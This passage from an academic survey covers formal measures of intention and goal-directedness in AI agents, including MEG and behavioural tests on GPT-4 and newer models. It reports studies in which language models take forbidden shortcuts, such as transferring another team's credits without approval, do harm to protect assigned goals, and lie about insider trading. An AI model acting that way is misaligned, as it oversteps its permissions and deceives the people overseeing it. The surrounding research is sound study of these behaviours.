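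The results depend on which alternatives the modeller compares the action with. Suppose Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school or clinic he supports at 1. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, another supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and either costs 1 to run. He picks the first, which is worth 8. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, he would switch to the other programme, which would then be worth 9, so he seems to intend only the schools. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by comparing his choice only with doing nothing. Doing nothing would be worth 5 if the schools were guaranteed, 4 if the clinics were, and 9 if both were. He would stop acting only if both were guaranteed, so he counts as intending both.

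Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before it can kill five others. The person who diverts it intends the collision but not the man's death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intends the death too if the model treats them as a single variable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and suggest using the single variable for someone who can't imagine the man surviving.

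### An outcome the agent could not influence

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, identify a flaw in this definition of bringing about an outcome. Their example is a program that recommends videos to keep people watching for as long as possible. It is told whether the user prefers comedy or drama, and it can show comedy, drama or addictive content that everybody watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which the program can't influence but which gives it a very high score.

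To illustrate the flaw, suppose that three situations are equally likely, an awake user watches for one hour or not at all, a sleeping user leaves the app on for three hours, and utility equals hours of viewing. The program always shows addictive content. We can compare this policy with one that always shows awake users the genre they dislike.

| Situation | Addictive content | Disliked genre | Disliked genre, if awake users were sure to watch anyway |
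|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, prefers comedy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Awake, prefers drama | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Asleep | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected utility | 5/3 | 1 | 5/3 |

By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends to affect the viewing time. Since the program can get one hour or three, and three is better, the definition implies that the program intends the three hours, which only happen when the user falls asleep, and not the one hour it gets by showing addictive content. Ward and colleagues argue that the program intends the one hour and not the three.

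Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed something similar. By their definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize, and they admit "hopes" would be a better word. They suggest that for hopes it may make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes, not just the best one. That would include the one hour but also keep the three hours.

### Outcomes in particular settings

Ward and colleagues repair the definition by applying the counterfactual to outcomes instead of whole variables. In their first, simple version, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action, were it also guaranteed to cause that outcome, would be just as good for the agent.

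In their first example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Say the payout is worth 10 to him, the garage is worth 1 and he doesn't care about the car. Starting the fire is then worth 9, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0. If he were going to get the payout anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, which is more than starting the fire, so he intends to cause the payout. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, which is less than starting the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows he will.

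The simple version also handles a robot surgeon whose patient will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. Suppose the chance of surviving surgery is 0.1 and survival is worth 1. If death were guaranteed without surgery, not operating would still be worth 0, which is less than the 0.1 expected from operating, so the robot does not intend the death. If survival were guaranteed without surgery, not operating would be worth 1, so if the patient lives, the robot intended it.

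But an agent may need several reasons to act. Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each benefit is worth 3 and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 4. If one benefit were guaranteed even if she didn't donate, keeping the money would be worth 3, which isn't enough to change her choice. If two were guaranteed, it would be worth 6, and she would keep the money. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a minimal set that passes the test, meaning that no smaller part of the set also passes. Any two of the three benefits form such a set, so Alice intends all three. Requiring the set to be minimal rules out the mailing list, because any set that passes with it also passes without it.

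The last refinement deals with luck. A setting is a complete assignment of values to the noise terms in the model, and it fixes everything that the agent's policy does not. Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome only in chosen settings, by means of what they call a contextual intervention. If an ordinary intervention would replace a variable's equation f with I, the contextual version with a set of settings w uses

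I in every setting that belongs to w, and f in every other setting.

The full definition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′ from a reference set. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if the outcome belongs to a set Y, and the setting to the matching sets w, such that

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with each variable in Y fixed, in its settings w, at the value that π would give it)

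and no smaller choice of Y or w satisfies the inequality.

In the recommender example, guaranteeing an hour's viewing in both awake settings raises the alternative from 1 to 5/3 (last column of the table). Guaranteeing it in only one of them gives 4/3, which is too little. Adding the sleeping setting changes nothing, because the app would run for three hours anyway, so the minimality requirement excludes it. The program therefore intends the viewing by awake users but not by sleeping ones. If w did not have to be minimal, the lucky three hours would also count as intended.

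Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. So an agent can't intentionally cause something it believes would happen whatever it did.

The definition explains why an agent chose one policy over another, so its result depends on which alternative policies are in the reference set. Recommending each user's preferred genre gets exactly as much viewing as recommending the addictive content. If that is the only alternative in the reference set, the inequality holds before we guarantee anything, so the minimal set is empty and the program intends nothing under this definition.

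Minimality causes another problem, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report for their own definition. Suppose studying lowers a student's utility by 1, good grades raise it by 10, and the grades lead to a job that raises it by another 10. Studying gives her 19. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and not studying would give her 20. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would give her 10. The grades alone form a minimal set and no minimal set includes the job, so under the definition she intends to get the grades but not the job. Adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment from good grades solves the problem, because the accomplishment and the job together form a minimal set. Since this model has no randomness, restricting outcomes to particular settings makes no difference, so the definition by Ward and colleagues has the same problem.

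### Requirements from the law

Ward and colleagues check their definition against a list by Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. Ashton wants definitions that courts could apply without committing themselves to any particular design of AI, and sets seven requirements:

1. The agent must foresee that its action could cause the result.
2. The result need not be likely.
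3. Judgements about what the agent foresaw and caused must follow its own view of the world.
4. Intention must not depend on success.
5. An agent that intends an end also intends the steps needed to reach it.
6. An agent can indirectly intend side effects that it does not want.
7. An agent can intend the results of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions.

Ward and colleagues claim all of these except the sixth. By their definition, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it does not intend to kill the passengers, although criminal law would treat the deaths as indirectly intended. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) covers such cases by adding foreseen side effects to two existing formal accounts, and it does not require knowledge of the agent's utility function.

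### The incentive to control a variable

*Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, approaches the subject from the designer's side. Before anyone has trained a system, its designers may want to know which variables it could use to gain utility. The paper defines an instrumental control incentive by imagining that the decision could affect one variable X separately from everything else. There is such an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and some possible decision d,

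E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

In the garage example, we leave the fire burning but set the payout to what it would have been without a fire. Bob's utility drops from 9 to −1, so he has an instrumental control incentive on the payout. The earlier *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes an agent with this incentive as one that can benefit from controlling a variable or would lose utility without that control.

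An instrumental control incentive is a narrower concept than the older value of control, which covers any variable the agent would benefit from setting, whether or not it can. A recommender system would do better if it could choose the opinions users had before they opened the app. But its recommendations can't change those, so it has an instrumental control incentive only on the opinions users form afterwards.

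For a diagram with one decision, Everitt and colleagues prove that an instrumental control incentive on X is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility:

decision → … → X → … → utility

Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion. There are equations under which the agent intentionally causes some value of X if and only if the graph contains such a path. For example, no path runs from Alice's car to Bob's utility, so Bob can't have intended to destroy the car, whatever the equations are.

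The two concepts share a criterion but are not equivalent, because the criterion only concerns what a diagram allows. Suppose Bob likes Alice, and losing her car lowers his utility by 2. There is now a path through the car. If the fire had spared it, Bob's utility would be 9 instead of 7, so he has an instrumental control incentive on the car. But he still does not intend to destroy it, since its destruction without a fire would give him a utility of −2. An effect that the agent regrets can create an incentive, but an outcome is intended only if it is part of the agent's reason for acting. Everitt and colleagues describe an earlier definition of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and others as more refined than theirs in this respect.

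### Inferring intention from behaviour

So far, defining intention has required the agent's beliefs and utility, which nobody can read directly from most AI systems. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition. They represent a system by the policy it would adopt under each possible intervention on its environment. The system behaviourally intends to cause a minimal set of outcomes, in a minimal set of settings, if fixing those outcomes in those settings changes its policy. The model does not have to include a utility variable.

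They call the original definition subjective, and prove that the two coincide under two conditions:

- The system's policy maximises expected utility under every intervention.
- It chooses its policy over the alternative only if that gives strictly more utility.

The second condition is needed to handle ties. If the garage were worthless to Bob and he would get the payout anyway, burning it and leaving it alone would be equally good. He would not subjectively need the fire, but an observer would see no change unless he stopped setting it.

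When the conditions fail, the behavioural definition can be too broad. It applies to anything that adapts, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge, and it tests only whether behaviour changes. The contrary mouse, which always takes the path less likely to lead to the cheese, could change course when somebody fixes whether it gets the cheese. It would then count as intending whatever result it had been getting. An observer can also predict only so much from behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how an agent will behave in a new environment, given only its past behaviour and the assumption that a model of the world guides it.

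### Tests on a game-playing agent and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to collect a coin while avoiding obstacles. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on this version, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. An agent trained with coins in many places collected the coin and did not head for the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second agent intended to get the coin. They did not check every set of outcomes that includes the coin, so strictly the test shows only that the coin by itself wasn't a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour.

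Whether either agent changed its policy is debatable. A trained network that has stopped learning follows a single policy wherever the coin is. If the second agent observes the coin's position, it reacted differently to a different screen. Ward and colleagues similarly question how well the terms "agent" and "policy" fit language models, and treat any difference in the meaning of a model's responses as a change of policy.

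They used this convention to test GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They ran a few demonstration conversations and did not measure how often GPT-4 behaved in a given way. In one, a user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 insists that the user call the emergency number. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

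In another conversation, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at the word until the user said it, and then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting, so it did not intend for the user to name just any fruit. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then "banana", as expected if it intended the means as well as the end.

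In the last case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Adding a sentence to a prompt fixes one outcome, but it also gives the model new information and may change its priorities, so the answer can change for reasons unrelated to intention.

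### Tests on more recent models

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) change the working environment instead of a sentence. They gave ten language models seven tasks on a simulated computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short, and the model can either request an extension or take credits from another team without the required approval. The researchers made eight versions of each task and ran every model three times on each version. The models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%).

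Four of the versions bear on intention:

| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful | works | 1.9% |
| Forbidden, useful | blocked | 17.6% |
| Permitted, useful | works | 8.1% |
| Permitted, useless | works | 0.5% |

Making a permitted shortcut useless cuts the causal path from the shortcut to success, and the models almost never took it in that case. Comparing a blocked procedure with a working one is closer to the test by Ward and colleagues. When the procedure works, it gives the models another way to succeed, and use of the forbidden shortcut falls by 15.7 percentage points, as we would expect if models that took the shortcut did so to complete the task. Telling the models that success was critical did not change how often they used the shortcut.

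Models varied widely around these averages. Two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut. In one blocked version of the budget task, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their benchmark records behaviour and cannot rule out every other cause. But the models' messages support the behavioural evidence, since they linked the shortcut to the task's objective in 78 of the 83 cases where the transcript supported the label.

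Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, study how Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct weighs its goals against the harm needed to keep them. They asked the model to compare pairs of goals by importance and pairs of harms by severity, and turned the answers into scores. They then gave it conflicts in which it could keep a goal only by doing harm. Adding the effects of the two scores explained over half of the variation in how strongly the model favoured harm in held-out conflicts. This supports the assumption that the model weighs the importance of a goal against the severity of the harm, at least when it answers with a single word or letter. It does not show which outcomes the model intends, because the researchers never guaranteed that the goal would be kept if the model refused to do harm.

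Intention matters especially in research on deception, since a false statement may just be a mistake. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) instead calculates a "deceptive intention score", which should be zero for a model that is honest or guesses at random. Most of the models it tested had nonzero scores.

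A consistent preference for one kind of falsehood is weak evidence of intent because, as Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, random choices can also produce one. A program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it will trade and hide the fact a quarter of the time. Biased coins could make this more common, but nothing in the program selects the lie because of what it achieves. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two falsehoods. Denying a trade that took place protects the profits, while admitting to one that never happened gains nothing, so a model that lies for advantage should favour only the false denial. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking behaviour without the supposed mechanism, but also direct evidence that what the other party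 knows can affect a model's preference for misleading them.

### Could intention be the criterion of agency?

Shkolnikov argues that even a genuinely deceptive mechanism would not establish that the model was an agent in the deception, because the goal might come from a prompt or from training, as an actor's lines come from a script. Ward and colleagues don't require the goal to originate in the system. Under their definition, GPT-4 intends to make the user say "banana" even though they gave it that goal.

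A more basic obstacle is that we can apply the subjective definition to any diagram, including a wrong one. Suppose we draw the size of the rock that blocks a pipe as a decision and the reduced flow as a utility. If a smaller rock were guaranteed to stop the water too, being smaller would be just as good. By this definition, the rock therefore intends to stop the water, and we can't detect the mistake from the calculation. The behavioural definition avoids this because the rock stays the same size whatever we guarantee. But it excludes the rock only by testing for adaptation, which Kenton and colleagues already do.

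Requiring intention would not narrow down the set of agents by much either. Suppose an agent's policy is strictly better than every alternative in the reference set. If we guarantee the utility that this policy would produce, any alternative becomes just as good. Some minimal set of outcomes must therefore pass the test for intention, so the agent intends something. Every agent that chooses well and whose choices matter therefore has intentions, and the definition is useful for identifying them.

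A stricter concept of intention could separate agents from other adaptive systems, but it is hard to say how strict it should be. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a legal definition under which someone acts with intent if they want a result, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition does not explicitly require planning. A program that learns by reinforcement which actions pay off, without any model of why, could arguably qualify if its reward counts as desire and its learned preferences count as belief, though the paper acknowledges that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. Once such a program has stopped learning, it may keep pursuing an outcome we have already guaranteed, and it would then fail the behavioural test.

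In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) treat intention as a matter of degree. They propose scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and averaging the scores. Nobody has yet validated the scale. Oddly, a system with no stable purpose but full marks on everything else would average 3.2, which falls in the second-highest of their five levels of intentionality.

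## Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

Suppose one mouse heads for the cheese 95% of the time and another 55% of the time. Both change their behaviour when somebody moves the cheese, so both count as agents under the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues, and both have the same diagram. Yet the first looks much more like an animal that wants cheese. Dennett's intentional stance suggests a way to express this difference. If having a goal means that the goal helps us predict what a system does, then a system can have a goal more or less strongly, depending on how much the goal improves our predictions.

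### Agent or device?

An early attempt to calculate this came from Orseau and colleagues, who compare two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A device explanation maps what the system observes directly to what it does. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Each kind covers many specific hypotheses, and averaging over them gives the probability of the observed behaviour. If we start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

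P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour under the agent explanations and M_d its probability under the device explanations.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on paths through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and makes random mistakes at an unknown rate. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

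| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | over 0.99 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | over 0.99 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | over 0.99 |
| In circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | under 0.01 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | under 0.01 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

The difference is 6.85 for the straight path, so that path is about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The third path counts as an agent's only because the calculation allows for an occasional change of goal. Without that allowance, the agent figure is 92.1 and the device explanation scores better.

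These numbers measure confidence that something is an agent, not how strongly it pursues a goal. The direct route and the long detour both get rated as almost certainly the work of an agent. The random path gets rated as 92% likely to be the work of a device, although neither explanation fits it well. Treating each step as the roll of a fair four-sided die would predict the path better than either, with a figure of 138.6.

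Kenton and colleagues object that the comparison fails for systems with very few possible behaviours. If a system makes only one choice, between left and right, a single bit describes its behaviour completely, and a description in terms of a goal cannot be shorter.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the device explanation with a simpler baseline, random guessing. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

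To calculate it, we need to know how a system pursuing that utility would behave, and few systems pursue anything perfectly. The definition therefore considers every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. For each level it takes the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random policy that does exactly that well. This avoids assuming anything about the system except its level of success. If Π is the set of all these policies, the score of a system with policy π is

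MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π of E_π[ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | parents of D) − ln(1/|D|) ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions D, |D| is the number of options at decision D, and E_π is an average over what the system actually does. The first logarithm measures how well π′ predicts the system's choices, and the second measures how well a uniform guess predicts them. The result is in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

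When there is a single decision d and the system has observed s, the policies in Π have the form

π′(d | s) ∝ exp(β × E[U | d, s])

When the rationality parameter β is zero, the policy π′ chooses at random, and as β grows, it favours better options more strongly. We find the best β by raising it while the real system has higher expected utility than π′ and lowering it while the system has lower expected utility, until the two are equal.

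The paper's example is a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, both equally likely. There is no ice this time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best β is ln 2, because the two options then have weights of 2 and ½, or odds of four to one. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is

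0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A uniform guess gets ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The mice that go to the cheese 95% and 55% of the time score 0.49 and 0.005, respectively.

### What the score responds to

Units of utility are arbitrary, so a score should not depend on them. Doubling the utilities, to 2 for getting the cheese and −2 for missing it, would halve the best β and leave the predictions unchanged. Some methods for inferring goals put a utility function into the formula with β fixed at 1. The mouse would then score 0.17 with the original utilities and −0.13 with the doubled ones.

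The score lies between zero and the sum of ln |D| over all decisions. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal one. Since the maximum rises with each decision, the score is best understood as an amount of evidence. Our 80% mouse would score 0.77 nats over four trials, more than a perfect mouse scores in one. Comparisons of strength of pursuit across tasks have to allow for this, for instance by dividing each score by its maximum.

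A system scores zero for any utility that its decisions cannot affect. All policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is the uniform policy. Π therefore contains only the uniform policy, which predicts no better than guessing.

A mouse that runs away from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19. The definition includes expected utilities below chance, where β is negative, and a β of −ln 2 predicts this mouse exactly as well as ln 2 predicted the other. The unsigned score measures how unlikely the system's result is to be an accident, and consistently missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently getting it. The paper mentions a signed version, which makes the score negative when a system does worse than chance. This version would distinguish the mouse that seeks the cheese from the one that avoids it, which the adaptation test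 cannot do.

A system can still score highly on MEG by accident. Suppose we treat the size of the rock in the pipe as a decision with two options, one that blocks the water and one that does not. The rock's size is always the first option, so it gets the full 0.69 for reducing the flow. If the same rock were found equally often in pipes of two widths and blocked only one of them, it would score zero. MEG therefore excludes the rock only if the modelled environment varies enough to show that the blockage is accidental, whereas in the adaptation test an experimenter varies the environment. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* names this as the main drawback and suggests calculating MEG under interventions too.

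### When the goal is unknown

If a system's goal is unknown, we can choose some target variables and take the highest score for any utility function of those variables. In the cheese example, there are only three cases to try: the system wants the cheese, wants to avoid it or doesn't care. The target variables have to exclude the system's own actions, because any deterministic policy is maximally directed towards doing exactly what it does. Measuring how directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore be uninformative.

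The paper also proves that if a system's decisions are conditionally independent of some later variables T given intermediate variables S, the system scores at least as high for S as for T. For example, if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, evidence that it is steering next week is also evidence that it is steering tomorrow. An evaluator therefore need not wait for distant outcomes, but cannot tell from the score alone whether the system's ultimate goal concerns S or T.

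The experiments use CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. On 30% of moves, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. The experiments use two sets of policies. In the first, each policy is optimal for a goal region of a different size. In the second, each policy departs from the best action at a fixed rate, and the rates range from 10% to 90% across policies.

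| Policy | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% errors | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% errors | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% errors | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% errors | 0.003 | 0.10 |

A small neural network represented the unknown utility function. Training may not find the best function, so the figures in the right-hand column are lower bounds. This is probably why the first row's figure is lower on the right than on the left.

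Scores fall as policies make more errors, as they should, but with only 10% errors the true reward already predicts very little. This is probably because a policy in Π makes minor mistakes often and serious ones rarely, while the policies in the experiment are as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues assume agents whose errors likewise don't depend on the consequences, so their method might rate the same policies quite differently.

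The results for larger goal regions show that the score depends on how hard the goal is to reach. More policies reach a larger region, so success is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the true reward therefore mostly falls, though it rises slightly at the end. The other score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this behavior better than the true reward does.

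### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. Several of their counterexamples are variations on the mouse example.

Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese from the maze. Every strategy is then equally good, so wandering randomly looks the same as pursuing cheese, and they conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. The zero-influence result implies the opposite, since every policy scores 0. They reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest possible score here, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The scores are indeed equal, but a score of 0 means there is no evidence of goal-directedness. A more serious problem is that the measure is too strict in this example, rather than too permissive,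 because a hungry mouse searching an empty maze does seem to have a goal and also scores 0.

Next they replace the mouse with a stone. A stone has only one option, and ln 1 is 0, so its score must be 0. They accept that the zero-influence result may already cover this case. But a modeller can still get it wrong by giving the stone three options, left, right and staying put, and recording that it always stays put. The stone then never gets the cheese, so it does as badly as possible at getting it. A policy with an infinitely negative β splits its choices evenly between staying put and moving away, so it assigns probability ½ to what the stone does, while a uniform guess gives ⅓. The stone therefore scores ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41 for cheese avoidance. This calculation is correct, but the score depends on options the stone never had.

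In the third example a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the zero-influence result applies, because one could draw the mouse's choices as leading to different states with the same utility. The result as stated does require a graph with no path from the decision to the utility, but the proof only needs all policies to have the same expected utility, and here they do. So the score for being in the black hole is 0 however we draw the graph. If the target variable instead records the side from which the mouse fell in, a mouse that always goes left is fully directed towards falling in from the left.

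The most serious objection concerns how finely we specify a goal. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. More generally, it is hard to distinguish a system that pursues one set of conditions from a system that pursues the same set plus one more. If all the cheese in the maze is yellow, "cheese" and "something yellow" get identical scores. Where the scores differ, the wrong goal can get the higher one. In CliffWorld, the policy that was optimal for four goal squares scored 18.9 for its actual reward and 35.4 for a narrower goal that nobody gave it. Changing the environment, say by offering yellow soap, would separate some of these goals, but each experiment rules out only the alternatives that somebody thought to test.

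In the last example, two mice move simultaneously while each observes the other's decision. This puts a loop in the graph, and MEG requires a graph without loops. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. As described, the example is hardly coherent, since neither mouse can see a choice that the other has not yet made. If each mouse sees the other's previous move instead, indexing the moves by time removes the loop, and we can score one mouse by treating the other as part of its environment. This works for a given pair of policies, but it does not account for how the second mouse's policy might differ against a different rival, so it does not capture threats and bluffs that work by changing a rival's policy.

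Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes only the fit between a system and a modelling framework, and they recommend studying goal-directed behaviour in simulations with many agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* already accepts part of this, since it treats MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides and warns that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right variable. The score depends on such choices, but it need not be a matter of opinion, because everyone who calculates it with the same variables, options and utility gets the same answer.

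### Motivation and ability in language models

A low score can also come from lack of ability. Suppose a mouse cannot see the cheese and always follows its sense of smell, which leads it the right way 80% of the time. It scores 0.19, the same as a mouse that knows where the cheese is but goes there only 80% of the time. If we add a variable to the model for what the first mouse smells, its score rises to 0.69, because it is doing its best with the information it has.

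For language models, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability by testing it separately. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the model does the task as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly. The mouse with the poor nose scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1.

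Their tasks involve stacking blocks in a simulated world. In one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower with two blocks chosen from a set of three, four or five, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but every reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate task, the researchers ask the model only for the height of one block, to find out how accurately it can measure. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks with the highest estimates. The average height of the simulated builder's towers is the performance the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities.

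Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with each number of blocks, in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1, the full score, on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information, though a full score was within the margin of error. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got a reading of 11.32 cm for one of them, more than any block's real height. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it took no more and built a poor pair of towers.

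The score separates motivation from performance to some extent. No model performed perfectly when it had to plan two towers of equal height and build them despite distractions and randomly altered actions, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost flawlessly when building was their only task, but did no better than the others on the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not nearly enough to close the gap. Telling it that its answer did not matter made it do worse.

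Another possible explanation is that models get worse as the conversation gets longer. The researchers checked this by leading the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation, and the models generally did better than on the undivided task. A harder problem is that the method measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to finish quickly and keep its answers short, in which case a model that stops measuring early could be strongly pursuing that goal. The models tested have also long been superseded, so their ranking matters less now than the method.

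Neither score distinguishes consistent failures from random ones. A mouse that always goes left and a mouse that picks a side at random both find the cheese half the time and score 0 for it, but the first may well want something on the left. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates such cases by splitting a model's error into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake, and variance, the tendency to answer inconsistently. It measures incoherence as the share of error due to variance. A high share suggests that the model is not consistently pursuing any goal, right or wrong. In a synthetic environment, variance came to dominate the error as models grew larger.

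In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in grids it could see in full. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% without walls to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, but adding a useless key did. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

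They then trained a small neural network, known as a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps had at most about 75% of squares correct, but on average they placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. They also worked out the best move on each map. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The researchers interpret this to mean that many failures come from a mistaken picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

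That figure is probably too high, because in open areas two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so even an unrelated map would make some errors look correct. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed ones, which would be strange if the reconstructions exactly matched its internal map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having reduced each blurry map to a single best guess about the two positions. Directly altering the model's internal activity changed its choices only when they altered all layers at once, so they have not shown that the information their probe detects guides the moves.

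Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of probes in general, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and their probes could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. This result bears only indirectly on the grid experiment, where the goal was known in advance and the probe was used to find the position of the goal square from a single model's activity.

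## Markov blankets as the boundary of a thing

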